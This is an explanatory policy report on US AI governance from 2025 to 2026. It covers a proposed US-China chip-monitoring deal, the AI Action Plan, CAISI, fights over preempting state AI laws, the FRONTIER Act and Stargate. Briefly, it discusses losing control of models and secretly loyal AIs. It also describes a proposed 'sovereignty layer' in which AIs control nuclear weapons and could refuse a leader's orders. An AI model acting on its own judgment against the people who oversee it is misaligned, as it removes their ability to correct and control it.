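The two governments first order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. They also trace existing chips by checking sales records and looking for data centres that use huge amounts of power. This would find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. Owners must then move their chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from both countries can see what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

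OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors remain separate companies and can still sell their models. But they must train them in the monitored data centres and keep them below a capability limit, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the limit at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend years using such AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. There is no world regulator, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, so each government regulates its own country's labs.

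The labs must also publish the architectures, training methods and safety techniques they use in their frontier training centres, though the data centres that serve customers stay private. 80,000 Hours says this rule would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and hidden biases, and make cheating on the deal harder. The agreement also bans the rapid intelligence explosions that could follow if AI took over AI research. If the deal collapses, each side can use a kill switch to destroy the computing power the other has added since signing, so American labs would have to fill their new data centres with chips that Beijing could disable.

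Compared with the Oversight Committee, Plan A gives the government more say over what every lab may build, but less reason to run any of them. The committee closes five competitors and concentrates half the world's computing power in one project, which perhaps twenty people control in secret. Under Plan A, several companies in several countries have similarly capable models, and outsiders can read how the labs trained them. This makes it harder for a president or chief executive to build an AI that is secretly loyal to him, and addresses much of Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a single project.

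The last step goes further than anything the committee does deliberately. Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are safe, the governments give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Elected leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. This would protect against a rogue president only if the researchers were right that the AIs are safe.

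### Does Plan A intrude too far?

Critics have compared Plan A to a surveillance state, because no government has ever tracked nearly every advanced chip and limited how intelligent a company's product can be. Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the chip rules look much like existing American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and submit to inspections, and few people call this a dystopia. He argues that Plan A would likewise mostly create more paperwork for chip factories and the biggest data-centre companies.

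This is a good answer for most of the public, because they don't own data centres. It is less convincing for the labs, which would lose far more than the time spent on forms if they had to publish their training methods. The plan would also affect other industries, because it confines the fastest AI-driven economic growth to special zones that all participating countries monitor. Congress would probably have to pass new laws for much of this. But inspection by a rival power has a precedent. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah.

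Some sympathetic readers question the plan's political feasibility more than its principle. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of the scenario was too strange to persuade policymakers. Alexander answers that governments in a crisis reach for whatever plan is available, so it is worth having a detailed one ready. He also challenges opponents to say what they expect the government to do instead once the danger is obvious.

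The deal would also have to become more intrusive the longer it lasted. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and Alexander accepts that a university might eventually train a dangerous AI on its own computers. Inspecting a few factories and giant data centres would then not be enough, and he concedes that stopping this progress entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two. If the safety research took much longer, governments would have to choose between watching far more people and letting the agreement fail.

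## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

While forecasters were imagining how Washington might take control of the labs, the new Trump administration wanted to interfere with them less. Revoking Biden's order had left in place the agency policies that grew out of it, so President Trump ordered a review of them on January 23, 2025, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

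Vice President JD Vance presented the new approach to foreign leaders at a summit in Paris on February 11. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window", a line that *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted approvingly. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (Mintz, 2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making sure that workers gain from it. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

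### From safety institute to CAISI

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

CAISI kept much of the institute's work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and test their models for capabilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick wanted these tests to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also look for backdoors in rival countries' models and oppose foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

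Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the core mission had survived. MacKenzie was more accurate about the daily work. A year later, two people familiar with CAISI said it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. But Carvao had a point about priorities, since a focus on demonstrable risks could leave the largest danger until last. A lab might lose control of its model before anyone could demonstrate that this was possible.

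### What the Plan recommended

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Its authors were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the investor who advised him on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, in his role as national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI" and should win it as it had won the space race. The law firm Goodwin (2025) found the word "safety" only once in the document.

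Much of the Plan concerned removing rules. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to find federal regulations that needlessly slowed AI, and to make sure agencies considered a state's AI laws when awarding some federal funding. It also called for a review of every Federal Trade Commission investigation begun under Biden, to check whether any rested on theories of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". A second part covered data centres and the power grid, and a third covered exports and security.

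None of this was binding. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws and policies, has the proposals under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and nearly all of them are jobs for federal agencies. The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) describes the Plan as a "should" and not a "shall". These were the items that mattered most to frontier labs:

| Subject | What the Plan recommended | Who would lead | Force on a lab |
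|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Test frontier models, with their developers, for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | CAISI | Voluntary |
| Objectivity | Buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias" | Nobody named; a separate order chose OMB | Binding on sellers, through their contracts |
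| Open weights | Help small and medium-sized businesses adopt models that anyone can download | National Telecommunications and Information Administration | None |
| Information sharing | Set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can exchange warnings about AI security threats | Department of Homeland Security | None |
| Interpretability and control | Start a research programme on understanding models, controlling them and making them harder to manipulate | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | None |
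| Theft and sabotage | Help labs protect their work from hackers and insiders | Defense Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Voluntary |
| Emergency computing | Agree with cloud companies on priority access to computing power in a national emergency | Defense Department | Binding only on companies that sign |

The AI Action Plan accepted that even experts often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, and presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in war and other work "where lives are at stake". A researcher worried about losing control of AI would want the Plan's proposed DARPA programme for a different reason. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought all three recommendations on interpretability and control looked useful for the security of frontier AI, and it welcomed the Plan's attention to weapons risks.

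The AI Action Plan's support for open weights is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document. The plan argued that startups, universities and companies with sensitive data all need models they can run themselves, and that American open models could become the standard in other countries. It left the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer". But if CAISI's tests later found that an open model could help someone build a biological weapon, the government would have no practical way to withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

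### The companion orders

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the Plan came out, and these did bind federal agencies. One sped up permits for data centres. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to finished applications (White House, 2025). Companies could choose whether to apply.

The third order dealt with the labs' products. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump complained that one major model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. He said the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", but thought it could be more selective about the models it buys. Agencies may therefore buy only language models that are truthful and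 acknowledge uncertainty. The developer must also not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a seller breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

On December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline, budget director Russell Vought (2025) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. Every seller must provide its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model was trained and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask for the model's standing instructions, its results on tests for political bias, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought told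 agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dated May 8, 2026, contains a standard clause for new contracts, which sellers must also pass on to their subcontractors. The clause did not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because officials were still working out how it should affect research.

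For a lab this is mostly paperwork, since it already publishes much of what the memo requires. A developer can also satisfy the neutrality rule largely by disclosing the judgments it has built into its model. The order calls the principle "Ideological Neutrality", but the only dogma named in its definition of bias is diversity, equity and inclusion. Vought left that example out when he restated the principle. Even so, the administration had established that it could use its buying power to influence how a model answers questions, while it was promising to leave the private market alone.

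### What agencies carried out

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked the Plan's 103 recommendations against public records up to August 27, 2026. Agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54, and were working on nine more. The remaining 33 could not be verified from public information, as some may be secret and others may never have started. The audit counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had produced the required document or programme, whether or not this had changed anything.

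CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With its British counterpart, it had also published a preliminary study of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. It wasn't clear whether other agencies had used the results. The General Services Administration had set up shared services that let agencies try and buy commercial models. A programme giving academics access to computing power had supported more than 600 research teams, but the government had not created the financial market for computing power that the Plan also recommended.

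The export programme had received 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any winners. The audit found no new government-wide system for enforcing checks on people who order synthetic DNA, which was one of the Plan's main protections against AI-assisted biological weapons. The Wilson Center concluded that progress was best on tasks an agency could complete by issuing a document, and worse on those that required building something or funding from Congress.

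### Speed against preparation

Supporters of the Plan thought American companies would stay ahead of China if the government let them move quickly. The R Street Institute's favourable review, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, quoted Sacks as saying, "We've got to let the private sector cook." Supporters expected the country with the most widely used AI to set global standards and benefit from them for decades. The Plan also gave a security reason for speed, which was that dangerous abilities would probably appear first in American models, giving the government a preview of what its enemies would have later.

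That preview came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. But IFP argues that the government was largely unprepared. The White House hurriedly assembled a task force, and weeks after Mythos came out, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to the model. The lead over China gave officials some warning, but they had prepared too little to use it.

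Critics also object that the Plan imposed no duties on developers. A lab could refuse to let CAISI test its model, or ignore the results, without breaking any law. The administration's defenders can answer that a plan has no power to create duties, and that a general licensing system would need an act of Congress. This is true, but Biden had imposed a reporting duty without a new law, and the Plan didn't propose a lighter version of it.

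If testing is to stay voluntary, the testers need to be good enough that labs want their help. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026. IFP estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Plan assigned to it. A bare version of the work would cost $26 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The difference in funding and staff seems to affect the results. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their new models in mid-2026, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

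The White House partly agreed about the money. Kratsios told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported, and the administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* went further and called on Congress to write CAISI's role into law. Such a law would help, because the White House has so far been free to overrule CAISI, and more money wouldn't change that. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and a Republican senator, Ted Budd (2026), wrote to the White House about the reports.

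### The Plan and the scenarios

Like the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal of eight months earlier, the Plan describes a race, but with a different goal. None of its recommendations mentions AGI or superintelligence. Under the Plan, America would win by having the best models, the most data centres and the most foreign customers, and private companies would do most of the work.

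In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shows officials its most dangerous model partly because it hopes for less red tape. The real White House offered to cut red tape before any lab had shown it such a model, and asked for nothing binding in exchange. The Plan's recommendation on emergency computing comes closest to the scenario's more forceful interventions. Both involve the government claiming data-centre capacity in a crisis, but officials in *AI 2027* plan to take it from unwilling companies, while the Plan called for the Pentagon to negotiate access beforehand.

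A hands-off policy in mid-2025 is only weak evidence against the scenarios, because neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner placed major government involvement before late 2026. The scenarios and the Plan differed over what would come next. Harris and Harris wanted officials to prepare to take charge, even if they never had to, whereas the Plan prepared them mainly to test models, buy them and help sell them abroad. By July 2026 the White House was already improvising. *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reported that the White House's response to security problems had "veered" from the Plan and left markets uncertain about what it would do.

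## The attempt to override state AI laws

A president cannot revoke state laws the way Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Congress has never passed a safety law for frontier models, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the closest US equivalent to binding safety rules for frontier labs. Since 2025 the administration and its allies in Congress have tried to get rid of many state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

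### What the states require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally.

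New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same transparency rules. It gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident and lets the state's Department of Financial Services write some further regulations.

Neither law lets a state block a model, and a lab can comply without revealing much. Charlie Bullock of LawAI points out that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a bare description of its practices, and that California cannot realistically demand more (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). In May 2026 Illinois legislators passed a third law, SB 315, which adds outside audits. But the labs would pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for their business by being lenient.

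### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly because budget bills have to be about spending. A last-minute deal for a shorter ban collapsed, and on July 1 senators voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

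The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, Republicans controlled both houses and failed to pass the ban in a bill that needed only a simple majority.

Republican leaders tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they hoped to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In a letter to congressional leaders, Rep. Matsui's office (2025) opposed any "sweeping moratorium" in that bill. Republicans had dropped the ban from the bill by early December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

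### The order of December 11

Trump then acted through the executive branch, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order used four methods against state AI laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster found legal difficulties with most of these methods.

The attorney general had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law conflicts with federal regulations, but there are hardly any for frontier models. It could also argue that a law unduly burdens trade between states, which the Constitution forbids even where Congress has passed no law. Courts have struck down some strict state health and safety laws on this ground. But a state law is not invalid just because companies elsewhere have to change their products. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although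 almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer them to the task force. The order singled out laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers, or that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The second category could include SB 53, which consists mostly of disclosure rules. The list has no legal force of its own, so states can keep enforcing the laws on it.

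States with laws on the list would also lose some of their money from a federal broadband programme, and other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Supreme Court allows Congress to attach conditions to grants if they relate to the programme's purpose and aren't coercive. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it rejected a threat to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money. A rule about chatbots is much less related to laying cable than a drinking age is to road safety. The president also has less freedom than Congress, because an agency generally can't add conditions that the statute doesn't support. Appeals courts split over the first Trump administration's attempt to impose grant conditions on cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials.

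Finally, the order called for a national standard. White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws but leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and state governments' purchases of AI. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure rule that would replace conflicting state rules, although its powers over state law mainly concern telecommunications. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain how its ban on deceptive practices applies to AI and when that ban overrides state law.

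### What came of it

The Justice Department set up the task force in a memo of January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global. The Commerce Department's list and the FTC's statement were due on March 11, but neither had appeared six weeks later (Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026).

In a legislative framework published on March 20, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two Democratic senators, Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz, responded with a bill to repeal the December order (Sen. Murphy's office, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*).

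The administration first went to court in April, when the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state law the order had named. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

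Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had decided whether to block it (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). A magistrate judge then barred penalties for conduct up to two weeks after that decision (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*). The decision never came, because on May 14 Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. The administration could reasonably count this as a success, although industry had been pressing Colorado to weaken the law long before the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. The equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have nothing to do with race or sex.

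On July 1 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its overdue statement, which said that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws. By late November neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order had not overturned any state law in court, though it may have made some legislators hesitate.

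### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to work with on preemption. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her to act. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

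The draft would establish CAISI in law and authorize $100 million a year for it. CAISI currently exists only at the Commerce Department's discretion. Labs would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, under provisions that Bullock says come almost word for word from SB 53. The main addition is a system of licensed auditors, who would check whether a lab was following its own framework and whether that framework was adequate for catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

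In exchange, states could not, for three years, enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as those on fraud. The audit system would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The disagreement was mostly about how many laws "development" covers. Bullock thought that overriding only the three state frontier laws would be a very reasonable trade for stronger federal versions of the same rules. But the draft defines development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Courts tend to look at what a state law does, whatever its title or wording. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.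 Bullock therefore expected the draft to override parts of a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many states' rules on chatbots for children. He called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Other safety advocates wanted to accept the deal. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that Washington urgently needs to start building the capacity to govern AI, and that waiting for a better bill could waste time it doesn't have. But the draft had little support in Congress. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. On June 16 more than 200 state legislators, from both parties in nearly equal numbers, asked Congress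 to remove the preemption altogether, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

### A narrower bill with stronger powers

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would stop states from adding duties for AI developers only in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. State rules protecting children would remain in force, and state attorneys general could help enforce the new federal rules.

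The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or use inside the lab if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No American official has had this power under a law written for AI. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the secretary would need new findings to renew it. The lab could demand a quick hearing and appeal to a federal court. Breaking an order could cost it $10 million per violation per day. Officials could not restrict a model on these grounds in any other way, which would make it harder to use laws written for other purposes, as the Commerce Department had just done with export controls.

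Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) decides which models to cover using the same initial computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order, and it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. This is a weakness because, as training methods improve, a dangerous model might need less computing power than the threshold, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

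### One rule or fifty

Trump's case for preemption is that companies can't cope with fifty sets of rules, and that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules". This argument has some merit for frontier models. A lab can't cheaply train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California would affect users in Ohio, who have no vote there. But the existing frontier laws are so similar that a lab can satisfy most of their transparency rules with the same documents, and California's governor vetoed a much tougher bill in 2024. The argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's original one, which covered thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI to screen job applicants or borrowers.

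A better argument for federal law is that the federal government can do things states can't. The Commerce Department has long experience writing complicated technical rules, and only the federal government can combine them with classified intelligence. Bullock doubts that Illinois could run a serious audit programme for companies based in California. But this argument supports adding federal rules, which could exist alongside stricter state ones.

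Opponents of preemption also worry that it would stop states from acting later. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the Great American AI Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). States have so far passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If they had to stop for three years and Congress did nothing more, the country would still be governing AI in 2029 with rules written for the models of 2026.

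### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. A broad moratorium with nothing in return, like the one proposed in 2025, now has very little chance of passing. Trahan has also changed her terms, calling on November 19 for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might demand faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal law.

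Democrats may prefer to write their own bill, and any bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump wants a national standard mainly to eliminate strict state laws, but floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed, would protect those laws. Until one side compromises, the state laws remain in force.

### States in the scenarios

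State governments have almost no role in the AGI scenarios. *AI 2027* mentions state law mainly as something OpenBrain would like Washington to override. This omission has mattered little for the question of who controls a lab, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets a state stop a release or help manage a lab.

It matters more for who knows what a lab is doing. In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, and federal officials are the only outsiders who know what the model can do. Under SB 53, a real company in California would have to send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks it had identified from its internal use of such a model. The summaries might be vague, but they would go to officials who don't work for the president.

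States have also given Congress something to bargain over. Obernolte accepted audits and incident reports in exchange for preemption, and he would have had much less reason to without state laws to preempt.

State attorneys general can also sue a lab without waiting for Congress. Florida's sued OpenAI around the start of June 2026. On November 15 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it too, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Both of Obernolte and Trahan's bills would leave general state laws alone, so suits based on ordinary consumer protection or negligence law could continue even if one passed. But a case like Bonta's might not reach trial within a year, which is about how long the whole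 struggle over OpenBrain lasts in *AI 2027*.

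## Stargate and the Genesis Mission

While his advisers tried to remove rules, President Trump also backed two large projects. On January 21, 2025, he announced Stargate, a private plan to spend $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI. On November 24, 2025, he ordered the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Both have been compared to the Manhattan Project.

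### Who owns and runs Stargate

Trump announced Stargate at the White House with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The fourth investor was MGX, a state-backed investment firm in Abu Dhabi. The partners said they would spend $100 billion immediately and the rest over four years. SoftBank would manage the finances and OpenAI would run operations.

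The data-centre contractor Introl puts SoftBank's and OpenAI's contributions at $19 billion each, for 40 percent stakes in the venture. Most of the $500 billion would therefore have to come from lenders, or from other companies that built and owned parts of the project. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, said within hours of the launch that the partners didn't have the money.

In mid-2025 the joint venture had reportedly still not signed a single contract, and Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Stargate has since become more of a brand name for OpenAI's data centres, which have several owners. At the flagship site in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built and operates the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. SoftBank was due to own the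 hardware at only two of the seven American sites that the research group Epoch AI surveyed in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

### What the partners have built

By September 2025 the partners had planned seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). In April 2026 Epoch AI found work under way at all seven sites and projected more than nine gigawatts of capacity by 2029, close to New York City's peak electricity demand.

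Far less is running so far. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings on the Abilene campus were in use by November 1, 2026. Oracle had confirmed six of them in September, and Epoch AI inferred the other two from the pace of construction. The campus had cost about $31.2 billion, or 6 percent of the $500 billion planned over four years, and almost half of that time had passed. Its computers could draw 824 megawatts. With cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly an eighth of what the partners plan across the seven sites.

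These figures leave out money already spent on unfinished sites. But none of the other six had any computing capacity in April, and SoftBank's large site in Milam County, Texas, still had none in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*.

Crusoe finished the first two Abilene buildings about a year after above-ground construction began, the fastest time that the data-centre tracker Cleanview had measured. Later sites have gone less well, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Stargate's developers are also building 6.8 gigawatts of their own power generation, because the wait for a grid connection can be very long.

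In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data center. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* attributes this to problems with financing and power and to changes in OpenAI's demand forecasts. Winter weather had also knocked out some of the site's liquid cooling for several days, which hurt relations between OpenAI and Crusoe. Microsoft then arranged to use an adjacent 900-megawatt site. The partners could change their plans without asking the government, which shows how little the White House announcement bound them.

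### What the government supplied

Stargate needed no new law or executive order. Workers started clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, eight months before Trump announced the project. The federal government put no capital into the project. Trump's main contributions were publicity, faster permits, offers of federal land, and help with foreign governments.

At the launch Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies generate their own electricity. In July 2025, alongside the AI Action Plan, he signed a permitting order that directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for large data centres and to offer suitable federal land, including land on military bases. It also directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support that could include loans, guarantees and grants. So the administration was open in principle to subsidising data centres, though Stargate's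 money was private.

Faster approval can be worth more than a tax break. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of a typical 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life. They estimated that a one-year delay would cost it $543 million, compared with $338 million for losing the usual state tax incentives and $61 million for losing the federal rule that lets companies deduct equipment costs up front. If the cost of delay grew in proportion to size, a one-year delay at Abilene would cost more than $4 billion.

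But the federal government controls only some of the causes of delay. Utilities decide when to connect a data centre to the grid, and state and local officials issue many of the permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that American projects were fast mainly in places with favourable rules, such as Texas. Local politics can also stop a project that the president supports. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres.

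The government had more influence abroad. During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners then announced that they would build a one-gigawatt cluster there, called Stargate UAE. They could not build it unless the US government licensed the export of the chips.

### The backstop dispute

Stargate's financing became a political problem on November 5, 2025. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps the government to help finance its chips. She said a federal "backstop" would make borrowing cheaper. Lenders are wary of AI chips as collateral because the chips lose value quickly when better ones come out. With a federal guarantee, they would also finance a larger share of the price, but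 taxpayers would cover the lenders' losses if OpenAI couldn't pay.

Friar retreated within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue to reach just over $20 billion.

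Altman's denial did not rule out other kinds of government help. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a separate matter. On October 27 the company had also asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. With such a credit, the public would pay for part of each data centre, though taxpayers would not be responsible for OpenAI's debts.

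Sacks had a good argument against rescuing a single lab, but it would be weaker if demand for AI fell and several labs got into trouble together, because many of them buy the same chips and rent from the same cloud companies. A future president might then face pressure to save the companies that lend and rent to the labs, whatever Sacks had promised about the labs themselves.

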